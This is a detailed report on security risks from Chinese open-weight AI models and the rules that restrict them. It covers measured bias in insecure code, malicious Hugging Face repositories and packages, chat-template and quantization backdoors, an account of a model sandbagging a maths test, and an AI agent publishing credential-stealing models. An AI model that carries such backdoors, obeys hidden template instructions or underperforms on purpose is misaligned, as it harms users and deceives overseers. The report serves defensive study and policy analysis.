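In *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*, Luria (2026) reports an October 2026 test comparing two customers who differed only in nationality. Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to write a hackable app for a US defence contractor than for a Chinese one. When the customer was a pro-democracy group in Hong Kong, the app was 28% more likely to expose each user's secrets to all the others. Even when asked for secure code, the model was 27% more likely to write a hackable app for the American contractor than for a neutral customer. Arghire covered this same test.

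Because the comparison is direct, this is better evidence of unequal treatment than Booz Allen's main result, and it supports the finding that Qwen3-Coder is affected. The 19% and 130% figures aren't directly comparable because they measure different things, though both are relative. "19% more likely" means that if half of the Chinese contractor's apps were hackable, about 60% of the American contractor's would be.

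Luria's company, Hirundo, then removed what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and all three gaps disappeared. On ten other coding tasks, the altered model produced working apps as often as the original. These results suggest that the political training and the insecure code have a common cause in the weights, as CrowdStrike guessed for R1. To establish that, someone would have to show that the same kind of alteration, aimed at an unrelated subject, leaves the gaps in place. Hirundo has a commercial reason to report success, since it sells services for changing models' behaviour.

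American models also react to irrelevant details about users. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) collected more than 35,000 programs from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, using prompts that described the user with 18 combinations of nationality, gender and experience. Compared with a neutral prompt, these descriptions lowered Gemini's share of working programs by an average of 1.54 percentage points and raised GPT-OSS's by 3.4 to 5.7 points. Security flaws showed no systematic pattern.

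A change in code quality after an irrelevant detail is added is not in itself suspicious, though a consistent change in security is more unusual. But Gupta and colleagues did not describe users whom American training data is likely to portray as enemies. A closer comparison would test how American models write ordinary software for groups that Western sources treat with hostility but the models don't refuse to help.

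### Telling sabotage from bias

Insecure code doesn't show why a model wrote it. *Model Incrimination* notes that worrying behaviour can have an innocent cause, such as confusion. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten examples, including one in which DeepSeek R1 seemed to be doing badly on a maths test on purpose. The model had read documentation about what would happen if it scored too well, and had often taken this as an instruction to underperform. The researchers work out what each explanation predicts, then change the prompt to see which prediction holds. They use this method to study a model's motives, but it can also help in studying a developer's.

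A saboteur would probably choose valuable targets, such as defence contractors and government agencies, while bias would probably affect whichever groups the training data describes most negatively. R1's results fit bias better, since its worst rate was for the Islamic State and, according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, its most secure code was for American customers. Qwen's results are harder to interpret, because an American defence contractor could be both a valuable target and the subject of hostile text. To distinguish sabotage from bias, testers could compare the code written for two invented organisations, one described in the prompt as hated but unimportant and the other as respected and strategically valuable.

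Some of the flaws also look more like clumsy work than deliberate backdoors. A spy needs a program that works well enough for the victim to install it, with a weakness the spy can find again. One of CrowdStrike's examples, a payment program for a Tibetan financial institution, was not valid code. Booz Allen found that MiniMax, after debating whether to help with a military task, wrote a program that tried to load six software packages that did not exist. Sabotage would be much more plausible if the same subtle weakness kept appearing for one customer and almost never for others.

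Researchers could also test the innocent explanation by taking a model that writes equally secure code for everyone, training it only on political answers like those from DeepSeek's website, and checking its code again. If it then wrote less secure code for disfavoured users, political training would be enough to explain the gap. Arbabi and Kerschbaum have already done that kind of training with Llama, though they measured political answers rather than code. CrowdStrike found that a Llama model trained on R1's answers was often more biased than R1, but those answers may have included flawed code, which could have passed on the bias directly.

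Any of these tests would need more answers than the earlier ones had. For a single comparison chosen in advance, researchers would need about 410 independent answers per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%. To search 120 variants, as CrowdStrike did, they would need about 1,000 for each.

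## Tampered copies and impostor packages

Criminals are probably more likely than the original developer to attack someone who downloads a Chinese model. They have repeatedly published malware under names like Qwen and DeepSeek, while nobody has publicly documented a major Chinese developer planting a backdoor. A careful user can block most of these attacks, but the same precautions do almost nothing against a dishonest developer.

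### From the developer's upload to a user's machine

Suppose a researcher wants to run a Qwen model on a laptop. Alibaba uploads the weights to its Hugging Face account. A volunteer downloads and compresses them, then uploads the result as a GGUF file, which packs the weights, tokenizer and chat template together. The researcher installs software for running models, searches for the model by name and loads the volunteer's copy. An outsider could have published fake software, imitated the model's name, taken over an old account or altered the copy.

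Volunteers' copies are very common. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026, and that developers typically release uncompressed weights and leave volunteers to make the versions that many people run. Safety researchers who study a model's internal activity are more likely to use the uncompressed files from the developer's account.

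### Impostors

On 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1, someone uploaded two packages called "deepseeek" and "deepseekai" to the Python Package Index, the standard source of Python software. They looked like tools for connecting a program to DeepSeek. When run, they copied the user's environment variables, settings that often include passwords and access keys. Positive Technologies, the security company that found them, reports that the index blocked both within half an hour of the first upload.

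By then the packages had 222 downloads. Only 18 of those came through pip, the usual tool for installing Python packages, and another 18 came from software that copies the whole index automatically. Probably very few people ran the malware.

A later campaign used fake models instead of fake software. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, describes 31 malicious repositories (project folders) that Pluto Security found on Hugging Face. They were disguised as small test versions of Qwen2 and had more than 32,000 downloads in total. The most popular one, with 28,412, contained only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access to the machine.

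Hugging Face removed the first accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. Pluto estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000. Pluto suspects a Chinese-speaking criminal because of comments in the code, the attacker's active hours and control servers rented from Alibaba's cloud, but it has not identified anyone. The rented servers aren't evidence that Alibaba's model developers were involved.

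Popularity is a poor sign that a repository is genuine. In May 2026 an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal information in text, reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) concludes that the attacker almost certainly inflated these numbers, since 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that fit one of two auto-generated patterns. Users who followed the repository's instructions would run a program that stole their passwords and cryptocurrency.

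HiddenLayer found nearly the same malware in six repositories under another account, some of them named after DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6. The criminals seem to have used the names of popular models, whether American or Chinese. The Hacker News (2026) describes a possible link to Silver Fox, a Chinese hacking group, through a server that also distributed other malware. HiddenLayer says only that the campaigns may be connected.

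The best defence against impostors is to follow a link from the developer's own website and check the account name. A scan of a fake repository may find nothing wrong. For example, Hugging Face's scanners checked the fake Qwen2 models for known malware and dangerous file formats, but missed what the bundled Python code did.

### Files that run code

The fake Qwen2 models worked only if the user switched on a setting that lets a model's bundled Python code run. Pickle files can run commands without that setting. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a supposed Qwen2 model that consisted of a single 10.2-kilobyte pickle file. Opening it gave an attacker a command line on the user's machine. The file had 108 downloads in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it.

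The file's size would have given it away, since even the smallest Qwen2 model, with half a billion weights, is about a gigabyte. The account's name was LQCTestingSpace, so this may have been someone's experiment rather than a crime. Counts of malicious models often involve the same uncertainty. The software company JFrog flagged around 100 dangerous models on Hugging Face but said security researchers might have uploaded some of them, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*.

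Refusing bundled code does not always work either. In June 2026, Pluto disclosed a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's standard library for loading language models. An attacker could put code in a model's configuration file that would run even if the user had switched bundled code off (SiliconANGLE, *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code*, 2026). The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x (SecurityBrief Asia, *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code*, 2026). In July, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three flaws with a similar effect in Diffusers, another Hugging Face library.

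An attacker could exploit such flaws through a repository published under any model's name. Users can protect themselves by updating the library and loading unfamiliar models on a machine with no stored passwords or network access.

### Abandoned account names

Many programs fetch a model by its author's name and the model's name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that when an organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the same name and upload a different model under it. Programs that asked for the old model would then download the new one.

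If the original owner deletes the account, people trying to download the model get an error message and may investigate. But if the owner transfers the model to another account before deleting the old one, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, and programs that use the model keep working. If someone else then registers the old name, the redirection stops and those programs receive that person's files without warning.

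Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which let customers run models from Hugging Face. In both catalogues, they found models whose authors had deleted their accounts. They registered some of the deleted account names and uploaded files that gave them access to the machines running the models. On Google's service, that access was limited to an isolated container. The researchers did this as a demonstration and afterwards removed their code from the Vertex model. Google now checks daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist.

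Alibaba is unlikely to delete its Qwen account, so the danger is greater for models from small laboratories and volunteers. Saraf and Balassiano found reusable names in thousands of open-source projects. Developers can protect a program by pinning a version, which means requesting one exact saved state of the repository by its identifier. An impostor's repository would not contain that state, so the download would fail.

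### Altered chat templates

A chat template can change a model's behaviour without any change to its weights. Let *m* be a conversation and *T*(*m*) the text that the original template makes from it. An attacker picks a trigger phrase *t* and a hidden instruction *h*, and replaces the template with one that produces

*T*′(*m*) = *h* + *T*(*m*) if the user's latest message contains *t*, and *T*(*m*) otherwise

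When the trigger is present, the template adds an instruction that appears to come from whoever runs the system, and the user never sees it. Otherwise, the model receives the same text as it would from the original template. A search of the weights for a backdoor would find nothing, because the backdoor is in the template.

Fogel and colleagues tried this on 18 models from seven families, including Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. In one experiment, the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% with the trigger and barely changed without it. The Qwen models did slightly better than most, with accuracy falling from 91% to 25%. In another experiment, the models included a link chosen by the attacker in about 90% of triggered answers, or 81% when the link was hidden from the reader.

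The same method worked on agents. A shopping agent running a Qwen3 model with an altered template sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server in all four triggered trials, then completed each purchase normally. On a standard test of agent hijacking, the attack succeeded 69% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B but only 19% with Qwen3-8B. Fogel and colleagues think Qwen's rate was lower because it often lost track of the hidden instruction or ran out of room during its long reasoning. They do not attribute the difference to safety training, so the lower rate offers little reassurance about Qwen's security.

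Criminals have since used altered templates in real attacks. On 26 November 2026, a security researcher scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads between them. In three of them, the template contained instructions for any agent with command-line access to download and run a script, according to Düzgün's *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026). The phrase "What is" triggered the instructions. Four of the five models were versions of Qwen, as listed in ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026).

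The other two models had a Windows spying program attached after the weights, in a part of the file that the software for running GGUF files does not read. Their templates were clean at first, but days later the attacker swapped in templates that made the models begin every answer with a command. If the user ran it, the command would unpack and start the program. People who had downloaded the models before the change had the hidden program but not the template that produced the command. Hugging Face has since disabled all five models, though a copy of one remained on another site, Ollama (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*).

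Five in 3.27 million is a very low rate, but the true number could be higher. Fogel and colleagues warn that attackers can disguise a template's logic to get past pattern-based scanners. The scan also looked for a particular kind of attack, so its total is of little use for judging how common attacks through fake packages or bundled Python code are.

An altered template is fairly easy to find by hand because it is readable text. A user can compare it line by line with the developer's version, or ignore the template in the file and supply the official one. The comparison is less useful for companies that customise their templates, since it also flags every legitimate change. Hugging Face's scanners passed the altered files that Fogel and colleagues uploaded. When the researchers published their findings, neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, whose software runs such files, had committed to a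 fix.

### Models that misbehave only after compression

Compression usually rounds each weight to one of a small set of values. If the nearest permitted values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. Many different models therefore compress to the same version, and some of them can behave well even though the compressed version behaves badly.

Kazuki Egashira and colleagues at ETH Zurich demonstrated this in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024). They started with a model trained to misbehave, for example by writing insecure code. They then trained the good behaviour back in, but kept every weight within the range that compression would round to the same value as before. The uncompressed model seemed safe, but compressing it brought the insecure code back.

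Compressing a downloaded model at home does not protect the user, because the compression itself brings out the behaviour. The practical defence is to test the version that will run. A developer could use this method as easily as a volunteer, so a clean audit of the uncompressed weights may not apply to the compressed copies that most laptops run.

### What each safeguard prevents

File hashes are the simplest way to detect tampering. SHA-256, a common kind, produces a 256-bit code, so an attacker would need about 2²⁵⁶ attempts to make an altered file with the same code, which is impossible in practice. But the user has to get the original file's hash from a source the attacker doesn't control, since an impostor can publish a malicious file with a hash that matches it.

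Checking only the hash of the weights would also miss a tampered chat template, because the safetensors format keeps the template in a separate file. GGUF avoids this by putting everything in one file. However, a volunteer's GGUF file has a different hash from Alibaba's original even if the volunteer did nothing wrong, so there may be no official hash to compare it with.

A signature made with the developer's secret key adds proof of who published a file. This would help if an intruder broke into a distribution site and replaced both a file and its listed hash, as long as the developer kept the key elsewhere. The break-in at Hugging Face last July makes such an attack more plausible. But developers rarely sign their models, and users are rarely required to check hashes, according to Trend Micro.

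| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Safetensors format | Commands that run when the weight file opens, and programs attached after the weights | Bundled Python code, altered templates, backdoors in the weights |
| File hash | Use of a file that differs from a trusted original | Anything harmful in the original |
| Signature | Files from anyone who lacks the developer's key | A dishonest developer or a stolen key |
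| Pinned version | Later changes to a repository, including after an account takeover | Harm already present in the chosen version |
| Repository scan | Known malware and dangerous file formats | New malicious code, altered templates, backdoors in the weights |

A matching hash or signature shows that a file is the one the developer released, but it doesn't show that the developer is honest. If Alibaba had planted a backdoor in Qwen, the official file would pass every check in the table. Investigators could still use the same checks to prove that the backdoor was in Alibaba's own file and not just in a copy that someone else had altered.

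### Which attacker is likelier?

| | Original developer | Third party |
|---|---|---|
| Documented attacks | No publicly known planted backdoor in a major Chinese release | Several malware campaigns under the names of Chinese models since January 2025 |
| Cost | Little computing power, but a risk of losing foreign customers | A free account and modest skill |
| Reach | Potentially everyone who runs the release | Tens of thousands of downloads in the fake Qwen2 campaign |
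| Ease of detection | No reliable method for large models | Often easy once someone reads the files, though scanners have missed many |

Attacks are also becoming easier for third parties. In November 2026 JFrog found that an AI agent had built and published credential-stealing models on Hugging Face, starting with a fake version of Meta's Llama. The first one ran on the agent's own machine 14 seconds after upload and exposed the agent's access keys, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victims. The agent was inept, but its operator lost little by failing, whereas a model developer caught doing the same even once would suffer serious damage.

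A single backdoor in an official release could affect far more people than all the known impostors together, even if such a backdoor is much less likely. Hugging Face's count for 2026 works out to around nine million Qwen downloads a day, so the 32,000 downloads of the fake Qwen2 models equal about five minutes of ordinary Qwen downloads.

The criminals in these cases wanted passwords, cryptocurrency and computing power, and they used ordinary malware or altered templates to get them, without needing to change the models' weights. A state that wanted insecure code in a rival's defence software would have more reason to alter the weights, and could do so through either the developer or a volunteer's copy.

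The absence of publicly known developer backdoors may only reflect poor detection, since they are very hard to find and tampered copies and impostor packages are easy to find.

Third-party backdoors could also exist undetected. Anyone could repeat the BadSeek demonstration on one of the thousands of Qwen derivatives, and Hugging Face's scanners would be unlikely to detect the backdoor. There is no record of either original developers or third parties deliberately attacking users through backdoored weights, so past cases can't show which group is more likely to do so.

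The evidence clearly points to third parties as the source of malware and altered templates. A researcher who downloads an unfamiliar GGUF file from a search page has more to fear from its uploader than from Alibaba. Using a pinned official checkpoint in safetensors format, with the official template and no bundled code, closes most third-party routes of attack. The main remaining risk is that the developer is dishonest, which none of these checks can detect.

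## What governments have restricted

Most government restrictions on Chinese AI cover DeepSeek's app or online service and apply only to officials. The main exception is an American defence law whose ban covers everything DeepSeek develops, including weights on a machine with no network connection. Proposals in Congress would extend the ban to Alibaba, Moonshot and others, and to models that others build from theirs. No federal rule currently stops an American company or private laboratory from downloading a Chinese model for its own work.

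### The bans of 2025

DeepSeek's app reached the top of the download charts in late January 2025, and the first restrictions followed within days.

| Government | Date in 2025 | What it restricted | Whom it bound | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January | DeepSeek's processing of Italian users' data | The company | Data protection |
| Taiwan | 31 January | DeepSeek's AI service | Government agencies, public schools, state-owned companies, critical infrastructure | Leaks of information to China |
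| Texas, New York and Virginia | 31 January to 11 February | DeepSeek on state devices | State employees | Spying and data collection |
| Australia | 4 February | DeepSeek products, applications and web services | Federal government bodies | Security risk to the government |
| South Korea | 15 February | New downloads of the app | The company | Data protection |
| Czechia | 9 July | DeepSeek's products and services | State administration | Chinese authorities' access to data |

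The Italian and South Korean regulators acted under privacy law because of how DeepSeek handled personal data. Neither order affects someone who runs R1 on their own computer, so neither needed a research exemption. South Korea let the app return in April 2025 after DeepSeek changed its privacy practices, but a company can't resolve suspicions about hidden triggers in a model as easily.

The bans on officials are less clear about whether they cover downloaded weights. The word "products" in the Australian order could include a downloaded model, though the other two terms seem to refer to software that connects to DeepSeek. Taiwan and Czechia were mainly worried about data reaching China, which doesn't happen with an offline copy.

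Some American agencies quickly restricted DeepSeek. The Navy told its personnel in January 2025 not to use it, even privately, and NASA blocked it on its systems.

The European Union's AI Act applies to open-weight models regardless of their country of origin. Since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Open models are exempt from some of the other paperwork unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. These duties fall on whoever releases the model, so a researcher in Paris who downloads Qwen has nothing to file. Britain's best-known step on Chinese open-weight models is the AI Security Institute's testing, which imposes no restrictions.

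### The American defence law

The strictest rule in force is in the US defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, the annual law on military policy and spending, which the president signed in December 2025. Section 1532 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove "covered artificial intelligence" from its systems and devices. The text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, defines this as any AI developed by DeepSeek or the hedge fund High-Flyer, and any AI from a business that High-Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20%.

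The definition covers "any" AI from these companies, so it applies to both a chatbot on a Chinese server and a checkpoint in an isolated laboratory. It presumably includes the small R1 models that DeepSeek made from Meta's Llama, since DeepSeek developed them. The definition is less clear about a model that an American company makes by retraining R1.

The ban also covers contractors, but only in their work on Pentagon contracts, so a defence contractor can still run DeepSeek in the rest of its business. *AI Supply Chain and Security*, an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, compares the ban with a 2019 law against Huawei equipment. The Huawei law went further, because it also stopped agencies from signing contracts with companies that used the equipment in unrelated work.

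Section 1532 does not automatically ban Qwen, Kimi or GLM. It required the Secretary of Defense only to "consider" guidance against AI from other companies that are based in China or another adversary country, are controlled by such a country, or appear on certain US blacklists. If the Secretary issues that guidance, contractors have to follow it too. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* summarises the section as prohibiting AI systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in general, which wrongly implies that Qwen is already banned.

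The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for four purposes:

- "scientifically valid research"
- testing or analysis needed for national security
- counterterrorism, counterintelligence and other military operations
- mission-critical functions

The definition of valid research comes from a 2002 law on education research and covers both basic and applied work, so a well-designed study of a model's internal activity would probably qualify. However, researchers have to get permission first, and there is no legal deadline for an answer. Many would probably switch to Qwen instead. That would do little for security, since the evidence that a model writes worse code for American users is stronger for Qwen3-Coder than for any DeepSeek model.

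The same act has a separate rule for intelligence agencies. It bans "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" on national security systems, including those that contractors run, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*. Those words ordinarily mean the chatbot and the online service, so the ban probably doesn't cover a file of weights. The Director of National Intelligence had 60 days to write the standards, which must include exceptions for research and national security purposes. A researcher may therefore find it easier to study DeepSeek's weights at an intelligence agency than on a Pentagon contract.

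Congress named DeepSeek without giving a reason in the text. Neither section mentions backdoors, data collection or copying, so the law doesn't show what evidence would justify lifting the ban.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress may use the defence act for fiscal 2027 to widen the ban. By mid-October 2026 the House had passed its version, but the Senate's had got only as far as the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 17 November Tiahrt was still urging Congress to pass the act (2026, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*). The two chambers have to agree on one text, and they often drop provisions in the process.

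Section 1651 of the Senate version would require the Pentagon to ban models associated with ten developers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Baidu, Zhipu, Moonshot, 01.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Xiaomi. The Pentagon probably hasn't already banned all of these models under its existing powers, because the Senate committee would then have had little reason to propose the requirement.

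The provision would also cover models "substantially derived" from a restricted one by further training, distillation, compression or merging. That would include American versions of R1, Anysphere's Kimi-based Composer 2, and probably many of the large American open models that appeared in early 2026. Including retrained models makes sense for security because some backdoors survive retraining.

The case for including distilled models is weaker. A model trained from scratch on Qwen's answers contains none of Qwen's weights, though it may still have picked up some of Qwen's behaviour. Semafor reports that the American company CTGT trained a model on answers from DeepSeek's V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts. Each pair had one prompt about China and a similar one that didn't mention it. The new model did not inherit DeepSeek's censorship. The test covered only one pair of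 models, and a planted behaviour might transfer even though censorship did not. But it suggests that the Senate's wording would exclude some models that lack the faults of the models whose answers they were trained on.

Four other bills differ mainly in how much they cover.

The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act is the narrowest bill. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, introduced it in February 2025 to make federal agencies remove the DeepSeek app, according to The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over ‘threat’* (2025).

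The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill from June 2025, would cover models from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The government would have to keep an up-to-date list of banned technologies, according to CDO Magazine's *Lawmakers Unveil Bill to Ban Use of Foreign AI Tech* (2025). SecurityWeek reports that the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of officials who assess risks in government purchases, would identify the technologies. A published list would save researchers from interpreting a definition, and the bill has an exception for research.

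Gottheimer's newer bill, the China FIREWALL Act, dates from 1 October 2026. Zhou reports that it would ban federal agencies from using models by "foreign entities of concern" and from buying software that relies on them. Under the ban, Anysphere could sell Composer 2 to a bank but not to the Treasury. The bill has exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. The research exception would clearly cover an evaluation that looks for backdoors, but it might not cover a study of how language models store facts that uses Qwen only for convenience.

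Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, introduced in early 2025, would affect the most people of any of these proposals. It would ban anyone in the United States from importing Chinese AI technology and stop American companies from doing AI research with Chinese ones. Critics warned that downloading DeepSeek's weights could become a crime. None of the other proposals would directly threaten private researchers who have downloaded a model.

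None of the four bills appears to have become law. Zhou wrote in mid-October that Chinese open models were not broadly banned from the American market, so Hawley's bill had not passed by then. The Homeland Security order that removed DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems in October would have been largely unnecessary if the first bill had passed. In late November, the House chairmen were still asking for a general ban on federal use. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

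### The administration's hesitation

The Trump administration has considered going further several times and has held back each time. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek, the chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. The administration delayed the listing to avoid friction with Beijing. Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, adds that President Trump was about to meet the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. DeepSeek was to be listed for allegedly helping the Chinese military and intelligence services, and neither that reason nor the diplomatic reason for the delay depended on what an audit of the model's weights might find.

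A listing would also restrict users less than many people assume. Just Security describes it as a restriction on exports to the listed company, while *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, describes it as effectively blocking American access to the company's technology without a licence. Practice supports Just Security's account, since Z.ai was already on the list when the government's own testers at CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face. A researcher might need a licence to send Z.ai unpublished American technology, but does not need one just to download its weights.

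A listing could still discourage use, because lawyers at a large company might advise against any software from a blacklisted firm even if the law allowed it. By July, according to the ChinaTechNews article, officials were considering cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchasing, which would also discourage use without a ban.

Zhou found that by mid-October the administration had still not listed any Chinese open-model companies over copying. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that its main new rule in November, issued on the 16th, restricts remote access to advanced American chips. Foreign data centres that serve companies in China and some other countries must now identify the end users. The rule limits the chips Chinese developers can use to train models, but does not affect Americans who download those models.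 Trump left the same day for a trip on which he expected to meet Xi for the third time this year, during what Tang calls a fragile truce on trade.

By the start of December 2026, the administration therefore seems to have neither imposed a general ban nor added DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot to the Entity List. That could change quickly if the truce fails. The paperwork for DeepSeek is apparently ready, and the Commerce Department already has the power to stop American companies from hosting Chinese models.

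### Copying as a reason for restrictions

The most detailed official complaint about Chinese developers concerns the copying of American models, not backdoors. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accuse six companies of copying through large-scale distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies extracted billions of tokens from models such as Claude and GPT, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly got around regional blocks by using resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from.

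The agencies date DeepSeek's copying for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of copied models includes two released after that, GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). DeepSeek may have used those for later updates. The discrepancy doesn't refute the accusation, but it suggests that someone assembled the list carelessly.

The agencies recommend three immediate actions for American AI companies: detect suspicious accounts, share information about them, and "subtly alter responses" to suspected copying. None of these would restrict the use of Chinese weights, but the last could still affect users. If Chinese developers train on answers that American companies have deliberately made slightly worse, people who download the next Kimi or Qwen will get a model that learned from them. That would be a mild form of data poisoning, and researchers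 who found odd behaviour in a new Chinese model would have to rule it out as a possible cause.

Chinese firms' copying of AI models could still lead to US restrictions. Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes a draft bill by Representative Bill Huizenga that would have the government identify offenders and consider adding them to the Entity List or imposing sanctions under a 1977 emergency powers law. Just Security reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also threatened sanctions. Sanctions could affect users more directly than an Entity List designation, because they can forbid Americans to deal with a company at all. They might or might not forbid the use of free weights the company had already published, depending on how the government wrote them.

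A Chinese developer could prove that its weights contained no backdoor and still face sanctions for how it obtained its training data. The Senate listed ten developers and the agencies named six, but only five appear in both groups, which is another sign that officials are pursuing different complaints. StepFun is accused of copying but is not on the Senate's list, while Baidu and Tencent are on that list although the agencies did not name them.

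### What a researcher with a downloaded checkpoint would meet

For a researcher in the United States, the rules depend more on who funds the work and who owns the computer than on what the experiment involves.

| Situation | DeepSeek weights | Qwen, Kimi or GLM weights |
|---|---|---|
| Private work on one's own machine | No federal ban | No federal ban |
| Work under a Pentagon contract | Banned without a waiver | Allowed unless the Pentagon has issued guidance against the developer |
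| A federal civilian agency's system | Safest to assume the October order applies | No general ban |
| An intelligence agency's national security system | Probably outside the ban, which covers the app and online service | Not covered by the DeepSeek rule |
| Pentagon contract, if the Senate's proposal passes | Banned, including derivatives | Banned, including derivatives |

Section 1532 mentions contracts but not grants, which American law treats separately. A university team with a Pentagon grant may therefore be outside the ban, but it should check the terms of its award before running R1. A team working under contract should ask about a waiver before designing an experiment around a DeepSeek model, because the answer could take a long time.

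The rules in force apply whether or not the machine is offline, although keeping it offline is the precaution that most limits the harm from a backdoor. A company that studies R1 on an isolated computer as part of a Pentagon contract breaks the law unless it has a waiver, while a start-up can give an agent built on Kimi access to its customers' passwords without breaking any of these rules.

Under the Senate's wording, a Qwen model that an American team retrained for an experiment could still count as Chinese, and so could a new model trained on its answers. Researchers who might later work with the Pentagon therefore have reason to record which base model they used.

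## What universities, funders and research laboratories restrict

University rules on Chinese AI mostly apply to DeepSeek's app and website, and several universities explicitly allow researchers to download the model. The US Department of Energy has a much stricter ban that covers DeepSeek's weights, and at least one university has extended it to the whole campus to protect its federal funding. Some institutions without a published rule also seem to avoid Chinese models, but there is little evidence for this.

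### Universities that treat the app and the model differently

The University of British Columbia restricted DeepSeek's apps in March 2025, both on university devices and on personal devices that staff and students use for university business. It did not restrict the weights. UBC (2025) describes a copy of the weights from a reputable source as "not currently known to be high risk" and suggests it as an alternative to the app. The University of Victoria issued a similar notice in May. According to UVic (2025), people who need the model for research can download it and run it locally.

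Neither notice requires the machine to be offline. A researcher could connect R1 to a command line and the internet without breaking the DeepSeek rule, though each university's general security standards would still apply.

*Specific guidance on the use of generative AI*, from Washington University in St. Louis, distinguishes local copies of DeepSeek from the public version, but says the university "cannot speak to the safety of the local versions" and will keep evaluating them. Most universities are in much the same position, since few could search a large model for hidden behaviour. Case Western Reserve University's *Exploring AI safely* is more relaxed, mainly warning people who want to try R1 to be careful with the official site and apps and to keep university data out of them.

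### Public universities under state bans

A public university must follow its state's ban, but it has to decide how the ban applies to model weights. Virginia's governor issued an order against DeepSeek on 11 February 2025, and three of the state's universities explained it differently.

Virginia Tech's *Commonwealth of Virginia Executive Order restricts access to DeepSeek* (2025) applies the order to DeepSeek's website and app, and refers researchers who want to work with "downloaded or containerized LLM models" to the university's research computing office. William & Mary's *DeepSeek AI no longer permitted on W&M wireless network devices* likewise tells people to uninstall the app. But under George Mason University's *DeepSeek AI Ban on University Devices and Networks* (2025), employees and contractors may not use university equipment to "access or download" DeepSeek. Read literally, this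 includes the weights, though the university may have meant only the app. A researcher there would be wise to ask before downloading R1.

Texas bans companies as well as individual apps. The list of bans that the University of Texas at Arlington gives its staff includes DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent, along with their subsidiaries and affiliates. ByteDance and Tencent also publish open models, so the list could cover their weights as well as TikTok and WeChat.

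In New York, which also has a state ban, Alfred State College's *Restricted App* forbids downloading or using DeepSeek on the college's systems. People can apply for an exception for "legitimate research purposes", and the provost, the head of technology services and the information security officer all review the application.

### Permission, and outright bans

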